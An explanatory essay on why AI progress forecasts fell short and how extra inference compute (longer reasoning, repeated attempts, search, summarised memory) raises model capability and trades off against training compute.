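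AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but it was closer to events than most forecasts that assumed slow progress. Todd says much the same about the heads of AI companies. He thinks someone who heard them predict a development within six months, and expected it in six to 18 months instead, would have done quite well.

The scenario's authors revised their forecasts as evidence came in. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, but in early 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

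### Unsolved mathematics

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

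People who answered later were closer, but still expected a long wait. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts were asked between 18 August and 15 September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected the breakthroughs, in July 2025.

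Todd gives two reasons for his own mistake. He hadn't expected models to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Only the first is an error about a trend. He couldn't have predicted by extrapolating benchmark scores how much of the models' skill at FrontierMath would carry over to open problems.

### Why the forecasts missed

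Some forecasters used an outdated growth rate. Cotra began with the average from 2019 to 2025 and adjusted it only slightly for the recent speed-up. The LEAP experts were even closer to the old trend, whether or not they meant to be. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires a doubling every 216 days, almost the same as Greenblatt's long-run average of 210 days. The 2025 pace of one doubling every 135 days would have given 5.6 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

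Others saw the faster trend but doubted it would last. In early 2025, Todd didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to its earlier average. He often put his forecast halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. The LEAP experts seem to have expected an even bigger slowdown in the longer run. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, but even at the old trend's 210 days per doubling, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach eight hours in September 2027. Superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to the old trend.

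In early 2025, it was reasonable to expect the fast trend to fade, because only about a year of data showed faster growth. Greenblatt pointed out that even the results up to August 2025 were consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by growth at roughly the old rate. Whether the trend really changed in 2024 is a separate statistical question.

Todd also says he misread progress on a logarithmic scale. When scores are low, steady improvement tends to multiply a score rather than add a fixed number of points. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

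FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale can affect a forecast. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in 2025. Another nine months at the same number of points per year would give about 70%. Forecasters usually fit a sigmoid to benchmark scores, which assumes that the odds of success grow by a constant factor over equal periods. Those odds rose from about 0.02 to 0.69 in 2025, a factor of 34. Nine more months at that rate would multiply them by 14, giving a score of about 91%. The actual score in September was 94%. Two data points are weak evidence for a trend, but most of the apparent acceleration in 2026 disappears when progress is measured in odds. Extrapolating in points would have caused this error whatever was driving the improvement, so the error is not evidence about inference compute.

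Another mistake is to miss a new source of gains, and this is the one most clearly connected with inference compute. In 2023, Jessica Taylor predicted that models in 2025 would still fail at puzzles like writing exactly 20 words with two words repeated twice in a row and two repeated three times in a row. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she later marked the prediction as false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Working longer would help with this puzzle because a model can write a draft, count the words and try again.

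OpenAI announced o3's results while people were still making forecasts for the AI Digest survey, so the forecasts made before and after the announcement can be compared. OpenAI reported that o3, a reasoning model, had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Most of the early error therefore came from forecasters not knowing what reasoning models could do. But o3 had new training as well as more tokens for reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra tokens. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were also too low, and the effect of extra tokens can't be isolated there either.

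Forecasters who anticipated the new source of progress sometimes expected too much from it. Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that o3's December results far exceeded expectations, but that the model OpenAI eventually released was underwhelming by comparison. When Epoch AI later tested o3 on FrontierMath, it scored at most about 19%. Some respondents whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high had argued that its tasks were especially suited to reasoning models. Epoch AI's reviewer also overestimated progress on FrontierMath, expecting a score well above 50% by the end of 2025.

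The time horizon evidence is only indirectly connected to inference compute. Horizons began growing faster at about the same time as the first reasoning models appeared, so a forecaster who used the old slope may also have been leaving out inference scaling. But the horizons of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also reflect better training, and Cotra's error doesn't show whether training or inference scaling mattered more. The same is true of the mathematical breakthroughs.

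Several misses have other explanations. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill. On revenue, the survey's starting figure was out of date, and revenue then grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would grow two- to threefold.

People were also underestimating benchmark progress before reasoning models existed. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus were too low on benchmarks but too high on other measures, including compute. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for another tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated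 progress in climate technology, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. Some questions in the 2022 tournament ran until mid-2025, so reasoning models may have made the later errors worse, but they can't explain the errors on Metaculus.

Bio Anchors, a model that Cotra published in 2020, is the best-known older example. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and projected that developers could afford it around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her estimate of growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference of more than 200 times over five years. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient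 each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, thinks test-time compute, which arrived in 2024, was probably too small a change to explain much of the error.

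## How does more computation at answer time raise capability?

A model can use more inference compute on a task in two basic ways. It can work longer on one attempt, with each step building on earlier ones, or it can make several separate attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel scaling. Most practical methods combine them, and nearly all work better when there is some way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

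### Longer written reasoning

A model that must answer immediately has only a few tokens' worth of computation to find the answer. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation and also serves as a memory, because the model can use earlier results in later steps.

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, using 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy was 0.3% with a budget of 4,000 tokens, 34% with 16,000 and 79% with 64,000. Much of the gain came from the model having enough tokens to finish. It ran out on nearly every attempt with 4,000 tokens, but on only 7% with 64,000.

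A model that reaches its token limit may not have needed more tokens to answer. When Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the model at 4,000 tokens and made it answer immediately, its AIME score rose by only 9 points, so most of those problems did need longer working. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same method added 56 points. Lucky guesses account for some of that gain because the questions are multiple-choice, but the model could evidently answer many of them long before it stopped writing.

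Longer reasoning also helps more when the model is good at checking its own work. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on two tasks. One was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, where checking an equation is much easier than finding one. The other was multiplying large numbers without tools, which the model was poor at checking. The trained model kept improving on Countdown with 8 to 16 times its training budget, but on multiplication, 16 times the compute added at most two points. After Setlur and colleagues taught the model to check its multiplications, longer reasoning helped there too.

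*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar pattern in much stronger models. The gains from larger budgets look strongest in coding, hacking and mathematics, where an agent can test its work. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

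$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore produce a right answer most of the time over many attempts, with no change to the model.

A right answer is useful only if someone can identify it. A hundred attempts at this problem would yield about one right answer. A good set of tests can pick it out for software, and a proof checker can for formal mathematics. Without such a check, a common substitute is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer. This works well if the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, but it's useless at 1% if any single wrong answer comes up more often than the right one.

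Even a fairly good checker may not pick out right answers reliably. For example, if 1% of a model's attempts are right, a checker that accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. The first answer it accepts will be right only about half the time, however many attempts the model makes.

The formula also doesn't hold when attempts fail for the same reason. A model that misreads a question or lacks a fact it needs will probably fail again. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a benchmark, and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve about 43% of them instead of 63%, and no number of attempts can solve more than half.

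Real failures cluster in this way. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a small coding agent up to 11 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, stopping when a patch passed the tests. The agent solved 41.7% of the tasks on the first attempt. If every attempt at every task had had a 41.7% chance of success, it would have solved 66% of the tasks within two attempts and nearly all of them within 11. It actually solved 52.8% within two attempts and 70.7% within 11.

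These attempts weren't independent, because after each failure the agent saw its failed patch and the test output. Liufu and colleagues had trained the agent to use this feedback, and it did better over two attempts than it would have if the second had started fresh. Without that training, the same model did worse with the feedback than with a fresh try, apparently because a description of a failed attempt can lead a model back to the same mistake.

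### Search guided by a checker

Checking only finished attempts wastes a lot of work. Suppose a proof has five steps and a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The model completes the proof about once in 100,000 attempts. If a checker can recognise each correct step, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 50 short tries. Tree search applies this idea when the checker is less certain. It keeps several partial solutions, scores them, extends the most promising and drops the rest.

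Game-playing programs used search long before language models did. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions a second and judged them by hand-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. It reached superhuman strength at Go while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was much weaker when it played without search.

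Search is harder in language than in Go, because a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a paragraph of reasoning can continue in countless ways. Judging a partial solution is also difficult, and the checkers that developers train to do it are expensive and often overfit, working on examples like those in their training data but failing on others. Reasoning models don't need a separate checker because they propose and judge steps in the same written reasoning.

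### Long runs with summarised memory

A single stretch of reasoning can't grow forever. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and in the standard design, the computation needed to relate every token to every earlier one grows with the square of the length. Models also tend to become repetitive when they write for much longer than they did in training.

One solution, tested by Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Cache*, is to have a model summarise its work and start again with only the problem and the summary. Their small model reasoned for up to 16,000 tokens before writing each summary, which was a paragraph or two long. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a model trained to work this way scored 40% with 16,000 tokens and nearly 70% with 512,000. Results were worse when the summaries were very short or when the full working was passed on.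 After restarting, the model most often checked its earlier result, but it also tried different approaches.

A run made up of several stretches can succeed where independent attempts fail. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the original model had failed 256 times in a row, then gave it 16 runs of up to 16 stretches each, for a maximum of 256 stretches. The model solved 20% of the problems in at least one run, and nearly 35% after training. Another 256 independent attempts would probably have solved a few of them, since some problems get into such a collection through bad luck.

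Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, used a simpler method with no separate summary. Their model reasoned in chunks of 8,000 tokens and carried over only the end of each chunk, so it had to learn to put the information it would need next there. They estimated that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, compared with 27 months for ordinary long reasoning.

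On long tasks, an agent can also store its progress in files and learn from feedback as it works. *AREX-2* (2026) describes an agent that worked for up to five hours on each of 188 programming problems and received a score after every submission. Its average best score was 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. The two comparison agents stopped improving within two to three hours.

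An agent may also stop long before its budget runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In two thirds of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. It usually stopped just after submitting work, whether or not that work had improved its score. Starting a new run whenever the agent quit added 4.4 points out of 100. Raising the budget may therefore do little unless the scaffold also keeps the agent working.

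### Several agents

Agents can also divide a task. In a large software project, one agent might plan the work, several might write different parts, and another might review the results. Each agent's context has to hold only its own part of the work, and together the agents can do far more in an hour than one could.

The gains from running several agents depend on how well the task divides. Ten agents can search ten parts of a program for bugs at once, but they can't test a feature before another agent has written it. Coordination also uses tokens. If the agents are copies of one model, the reviewer may miss the mistakes that the agent that wrote the code tends to make, for the same reason that repeated attempts by one model can all fail.

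### How to read a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

Developers usually show the gains from inference compute on a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute by ten. The score often rises in a straight line, at least in the middle of its range:

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

The philosopher Toby Ord warned in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such a line makes progress look more impressive than it is, because each equal gain multiplies the cost by the same factor. If $b$ is 10 points and a model scores 30% at \$1 per task, it will need \$10 to score 40%, \$100 to score 50% and \$1,000 to score 60%. The line was much steeper in OpenAI's first chart for o1, where accuracy on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80% over roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Each 10-point gain therefore took a little more than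 twice as much compute as the last.

Simple repetition can produce the same shape. *Large Language Monkeys*, which Ord cites, ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Between about 20% and 80% of problems solved, the results were again close to a straight line. The repeated-attempts formula suggests why. A problem with a 1% chance of success per attempt takes around 100 attempts, and one with a 0.1% chance takes around 1,000. If a benchmark has about as many problems at each tenfold step in difficulty, every tenfold increase in attempts solves about the same number of additional problems. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute-force repetition, but the chart alone couldn't show that.

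Comparisons between models are easy to misread for the same reason. When OpenAI announced o3, its score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, was far above o1's. But the most expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1, and OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost. OpenAI had also trained o3 on puzzles of the same kind as the benchmark's. Some of the difference must come from o3 being a better model, but Ord couldn't tell how much.

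Ord suggests two signs of strong scaling. One is a steeper line, which means each further gain requires a smaller multiple of compute. The other is a higher plateau, for example if an old method stops improving at 40% and a new one reaches 80%. Moving the whole curve to the left, so that every score takes a third as much compute, is useful but less important, because further gains still require the same multiples as before. He would like developers to plot new models, old models, brute force and people over the same range of budgets. METR did part of this for RE-Bench, and the human line was steeper than any model's.

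People set a demanding standard because their costs rise only in proportion to the length of the task, so two days of work cost about twice as much as one. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt expects models to behave similarly on short tasks and then level off, needing more and more compute for each increase in task length. His curves are illustrations rather than measurements, but AISI's data fit the first part of his prediction. Among tasks that agents solved, doubling the human time multiplied the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. Costs that grow this way don't indicate weak scaling, because the agent is doing a bigger job.

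### Scaling beyond the training budget

As a model uses more compute per task, its performance may level off soon after it passes the amount it used per task in training, or it may keep improving. James Tillman, in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), argues that forecasters should treat these as different phenomena. In his example, developers train a model on reasoning of up to 100,000 tokens. If the model can use only what it practised, it will stop improving beyond 100,000 tokens. If it has learned a more general way of working, it may keep improving with a million or a billion tokens. He calls this ability compute extrapolation.

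To keep a few unusually long training tasks from changing the answer, Tillman defines the training budget $N$ so that at least 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used no more than $N$. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers.

The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. For example, a model that stops improving at $20N$ has a ceiling of 20.

The slope compares progress beyond $N$ with the earlier trend. Let $f(C)$ be the curve fitted to performance at budgets below $N$. At a larger budget $C$, the slope is the number $s$ that satisfies

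$$\text{performance}(C) = f(N) + s\,[\,f(C) - f(N)\,]$$

For example, suppose a model scores 50% at $N$ and the earlier curve predicts 60% at $10N$. The slope is 1 if the model scores 60% at $10N$, 0.5 if it scores 55%, and 0 if it scores 50%.

Early reasoning models seem to have had very little ability to use more reasoning than they had seen in training. Tillman thinks this was true of o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and Setlur and colleagues found much the same in several open models in mid-2025. At 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training budgets, the open models did hardly any better on AIME than at 16,000.

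To test the cause directly, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B further on mathematics, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, and compared the result with the original model.

| Token budget in the test | Original model's AIME score | Score after training with an 8,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
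| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The training helped a lot at 8,000 tokens but did harm at 32,000 and above. In Tillman's terms, the trained model has a ceiling of about 2. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added 28 points. The next doubling added only 6, a slope of roughly 0.2, and the slope then fell towards zero.

This probably happened because the training counted any attempt that hit the limit as a failure, which taught the model to keep its reasoning short. With a 64,000-token budget, it used only about 6,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the original model. Forcing a similar model, trained with a 4,000-token limit, to keep reasoning didn't raise its AIME score. Training on easier problems, which rarely hit the limit, did much less damage. The same reversal appeared in two other model families, but all three models were small, and large developers can train with much higher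 limits.

With newer methods, models can keep improving when they use more tokens than they did in training. Aghajohari and colleagues trained two versions of a model with a budget of 24,000 tokens. Beyond that budget, the version that reasoned in chunks kept improving, while the ordinary one levelled off. Wu and colleagues' model kept improving up to 512,000 tokens, 32 times the length of a single stretch in training. The multiple is smaller if you count whole chains of stretches, because later training started from summaries of earlier work. Even the original model, which had not been trained in the method, gained 17 points between 16,000 and 192,000 tokens.

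Sometimes the scaffold affects an agent's gains from extra attempts more than the training does. Liufu and colleagues trained their coding agent on at most two attempts per chain, and it gained 18 points between its second attempt and its eleventh. A model trained only on single attempts gained 19 points. Training on two-attempt chains raised the agent's score at every budget, but both models extrapolated about equally well to more attempts, probably because both got test results after each failure.

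The evidence for the best commercial models is indirect, because companies don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. Tillman believes that developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains. AISI found that the latest models were still improving on hacking tasks at 100 million tokens. Training on many tasks of that length would be extremely expensive, so this budget may well be far above $N$.

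### Why extrapolation can surprise a forecaster

If a model can't use more compute per answer than it used in training, its score at a generous but ordinary budget is close to the best it can achieve by reasoning longer. Developers can raise the training token limit for the next model, which may help even when test budgets stay the same. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) reports that models trained with higher token limits did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems, even though all the models were tested with the same limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the training limit requires new training, so the gains arrive with new models and gradually become part of the trend by release date.

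How well a model extrapolates to larger compute budgets can change what it can do without changing its ordinary scores. Imagine two models that both score 50% at $N$ and have gained 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute up to that point. Beyond $N$, the first stops improving (a slope of 0) and the second improves at half the earlier rate (a slope of 0.5). They score the same on every test at $N$ or below, but at $1{,}000N$ the first still scores 50% and the second scores 65%. If a later model raises the slope to 1, it will score 80% at that budget, with the same ordinary score. A forecaster who fitted a line to ordinary scores would not have seen either jump coming.

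Extrapolation also lets capability rise after a model's release, when someone builds a better scaffold or spends more. Tillman expects better memory management and better coordination between agents to raise the ceiling and the slope. He thinks this will especially speed up the most impressive achievements and make it harder to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

Cost still limits the gains from extra compute. In the example, the model with a slope of 0.5 needs 100 times as much compute for each further 10 points, which few everyday tasks could justify. Surprises are more likely on problems that are valuable enough to justify the expense and have solutions that are easy enough to check, such as finding a serious security flaw or proving a famous conjecture.

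## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

A model can often match another that had ten times its training compute by using roughly 14 to 25 times as many tokens. This estimate is based on little data, and it holds only over a limited range and for problems that the weaker model has some chance of solving. Within that range, the effect is large enough to make a forecast based on training compute alone predict capabilities several years too late.

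### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters compare different kinds of improvement by converting them into training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call the result the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute $C$, add the improvement, and measure the model's score. They then estimate the training compute $C'$ that would have produced the same score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. If a model with a calculator does as well as a plain model with five times its training compute, the calculator has a gain of 5.

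A gain measured on one benchmark applies only to that benchmark. For example, a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, while more training compute tends to help with almost everything.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the method to early reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored about as well as GPT-4o would have with nine times its training compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was that reasoning improved scores as much as multiplying training compute by about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

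That figure combines the benefits of reasoning training and longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the two benefits. They were about equal. If the total gain was tenfold, each contributed a factor of about three. Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so by this rough calculation a tenfold increase in tokens was worth only two to three times the training compute.

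### Equal-capability curves

A compute-equivalent gain compares only two points. An equal-capability curve shows the whole trade-off. It plots training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, and connects every combination that gives the same score. If a tenfold increase in inference compute always replaced the same multiple of training compute, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

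Measured curves look more like an L. The curve is almost vertical on the left, because a model with too little training can't reach the score however much inference compute it uses. It is almost flat along the bottom, because a model has to run at least once, so extra training can't reduce inference compute any further. Training and inference compute can usefully replace each other around the bend.

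Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search could replace training compute in the board game Hex, using about 200 small game-playing networks. He varied how many positions the program searched before each move. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed the program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than improving it through training. He suggested that the two can replace each other because search only has to improve the current move, while training has to improve play in every position.

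The usual estimate for language models comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published in 2023. They studied several techniques, including repeated attempts and tree search, and found that the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute differs between kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
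|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need particular facts or narrow skills | 1–2 orders of magnitude | About 1 |
| Tasks with a chain of reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

The last row is the least certain. Villalobos and Atkinson had to extend their fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. They also wrote before reasoning models existed and had too little data to quantify the effect of chain of thought, the technique closest to what reasoning models do.

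Later writers often repeat Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, but repetition doesn't make it better supported. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites them when he equates a tenfold increase in inference compute with using 3 to 10 times the training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, interpret the same work as a one-for-one trade, in which doubling training compute halves the inference compute needed.

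### An estimate from recent models

Fernando Ruiloba Portilla made a new estimate during a fellowship at MIRI, a research organisation that has proposed an international halt to superintelligence development. For *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), he matched scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the models by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, from $10^{22}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, and divided the test runs into eight bands by tokens used. He then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

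Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, and scores levelled off as token use rose. On a plot of training compute against tokens, combinations of the two with similar scores formed rough L-shapes.

Ruiloba Portilla estimated an exchange rate by comparing where the curve for each training band reached 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million. He calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the printed counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Unless one of the printed counts is wrong, 1.16 is the better figure. It is very close to Jones's 1.18 for Hex, probably by coincidence. A similar comparison on a test of reasoning over long documents gave about one order of magnitude.

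All of this depends on a small number of models, and many of their training compute figures are estimates because developers of closed models rarely disclose them. The models also differ in ways other than compute. The runs with the most tokens probably come mainly from reasoning models, in which case some of the apparent benefit of extra tokens comes from reasoning training.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a smaller model performs fewer operations per token. Under the standard recipe for efficient training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Each token therefore takes about a third as many operations, so using 14 times as many tokens takes only about 4.5 times as much computation.

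### What a training-only projection misses

Let $T$ be the logarithm (to base 10) of training compute and $I$ the logarithm of the tokens used per task. If one unit of capability is the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute, then

$$C = T + a\,I$$

This is the earlier model of capability with elicitation held fixed, and $a$ is now the value of inference compute relative to training compute. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes $1/a$ orders of magnitude of inference compute. The stated figure of 1.4 gives $a = 0.71$, and the printed token counts give $a = 0.86$, so $a$ is between about 0.7 and 0.9. Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks gives 0.5 to 1. Toby Ord uses 0.7 as a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

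Suppose training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and inference budgets grow by one. A forecaster who measured the effect of training compute correctly but left out inference would project only the yearly capability gain from 0.6 orders of magnitude more training compute.

| Growth in capability, in orders of magnitude of training compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
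|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only projection | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Actual growth if $a = 0.7$ | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Actual growth if $a = 0.9$ | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Growth missed | 0.7–0.9 | 1.4–1.8 | 2.1–2.7 |

The projection misses 54% to 60% of the growth. After two years, the best models perform as if they had 25 to 63 times as much training compute as they do. The projection takes 4.3 to 5 years to reach that level, so it is two to three years late.

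The assumed growth rate for training compute is realistic for recent years. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate of four- to fivefold a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude, though Ord thinks growth in pre-training compute has since slowed. The assumed tenfold growth in inference budgets is just a round number. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that total capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but the added capacity could go to more tasks as well as to larger budgets per task.

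A forecast based on release dates would underestimate capabilities by less, because its slope already includes the past growth of inference budgets. If budgets had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year and then began growing by a full order of magnitude a year, the underestimate would grow by 0.35 to 0.45 units a year.

How large a forecasting error looks depends on the measure of capability. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that general capability indices rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, while benchmark scores can't pass 100%. They estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. A forecast that missed a factor of 25 to 63 in compute would therefore predict a score of 90% when it should have predicted about 95%, which hardly looks like a mistake. The same miss would be obvious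 on a scale without a maximum, such as the time horizon.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that more inference compute always helps, but in real models the gains level off. Villalobos and Atkinson found that most techniques can replace training compute with inference compute over one or two orders of magnitude of extra inference. Combining techniques extends this to two or three, or further when checking answers takes little compute. In the illustration, inference budgets would pass that limit within about three years. The projection would still be too low after that, but the gap between it and actual capabilities would stop growing until developers found ways to use larger budgets.

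Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens used by the highest-scoring run generally rose from one half-year to the next, although scores still levelled off in every period. These plateaus are hard to interpret because each curve joins results from different models. A model that uses a huge number of tokens and scores poorly may be inefficient, so its score is little evidence of whether a better model would benefit from the same number of tokens. He also left out repeated attempts.

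The value of $a$ also depends on the kind of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's chart for o1 to compare reinforcement learning with inference. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. He concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, which makes $a$ equal to 2 for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats this figure cautiously, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and better algorithms can make reinforcement learning much more efficient.

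A forecaster at the AI Futures Project replied to Ord that any single exchange rate between training and inference compute hides the effect of task difficulty. In the group's model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. By Ord's rates, GPT-4 could make up the difference with a million times more inference compute if the gain came entirely from pre-training, or 100 times more if it came entirely from reinforcement learning. But in METR's results, GPT-4o's time horizon levels off at about ten minutes as it uses more tokens, while GPT-5's reaches more than two hours. GPT-5 has little or no cost advantage on ten-minute tasks, but no practical budget would let the older model catch up on two-hour tasks.

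This is a good reason not to apply the formula to the hardest tasks, which are often the ones forecasters care about most. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because GPT-4o had no reasoning training and so had never learned to use a long run. Two reasoning models of different sizes might be closer.

Results differ on whether inference compute helps with hard problems, partly because researchers define "hard" differently. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared a small model that used extra inference compute with a model 14 times larger. The small model often did better on easy and medium questions, but extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the largest gains on hard questions. With 15 to 20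 times the compute, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones.

In the second experiment, a question counted as hard if the model solved it less than a quarter of the time. The model already got some of these right, so extra inference compute could improve its results. A weaker model with a lot of inference compute can therefore catch up to a stronger one on problems the weaker model sometimes solves, but still be unable to do the tasks that make the stronger model important.

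More training can also increase the benefit of each extra token. Ruiloba Portilla compared the scores of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model, which had about nine times the training compute, did better on every benchmark at every setting. It also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks.

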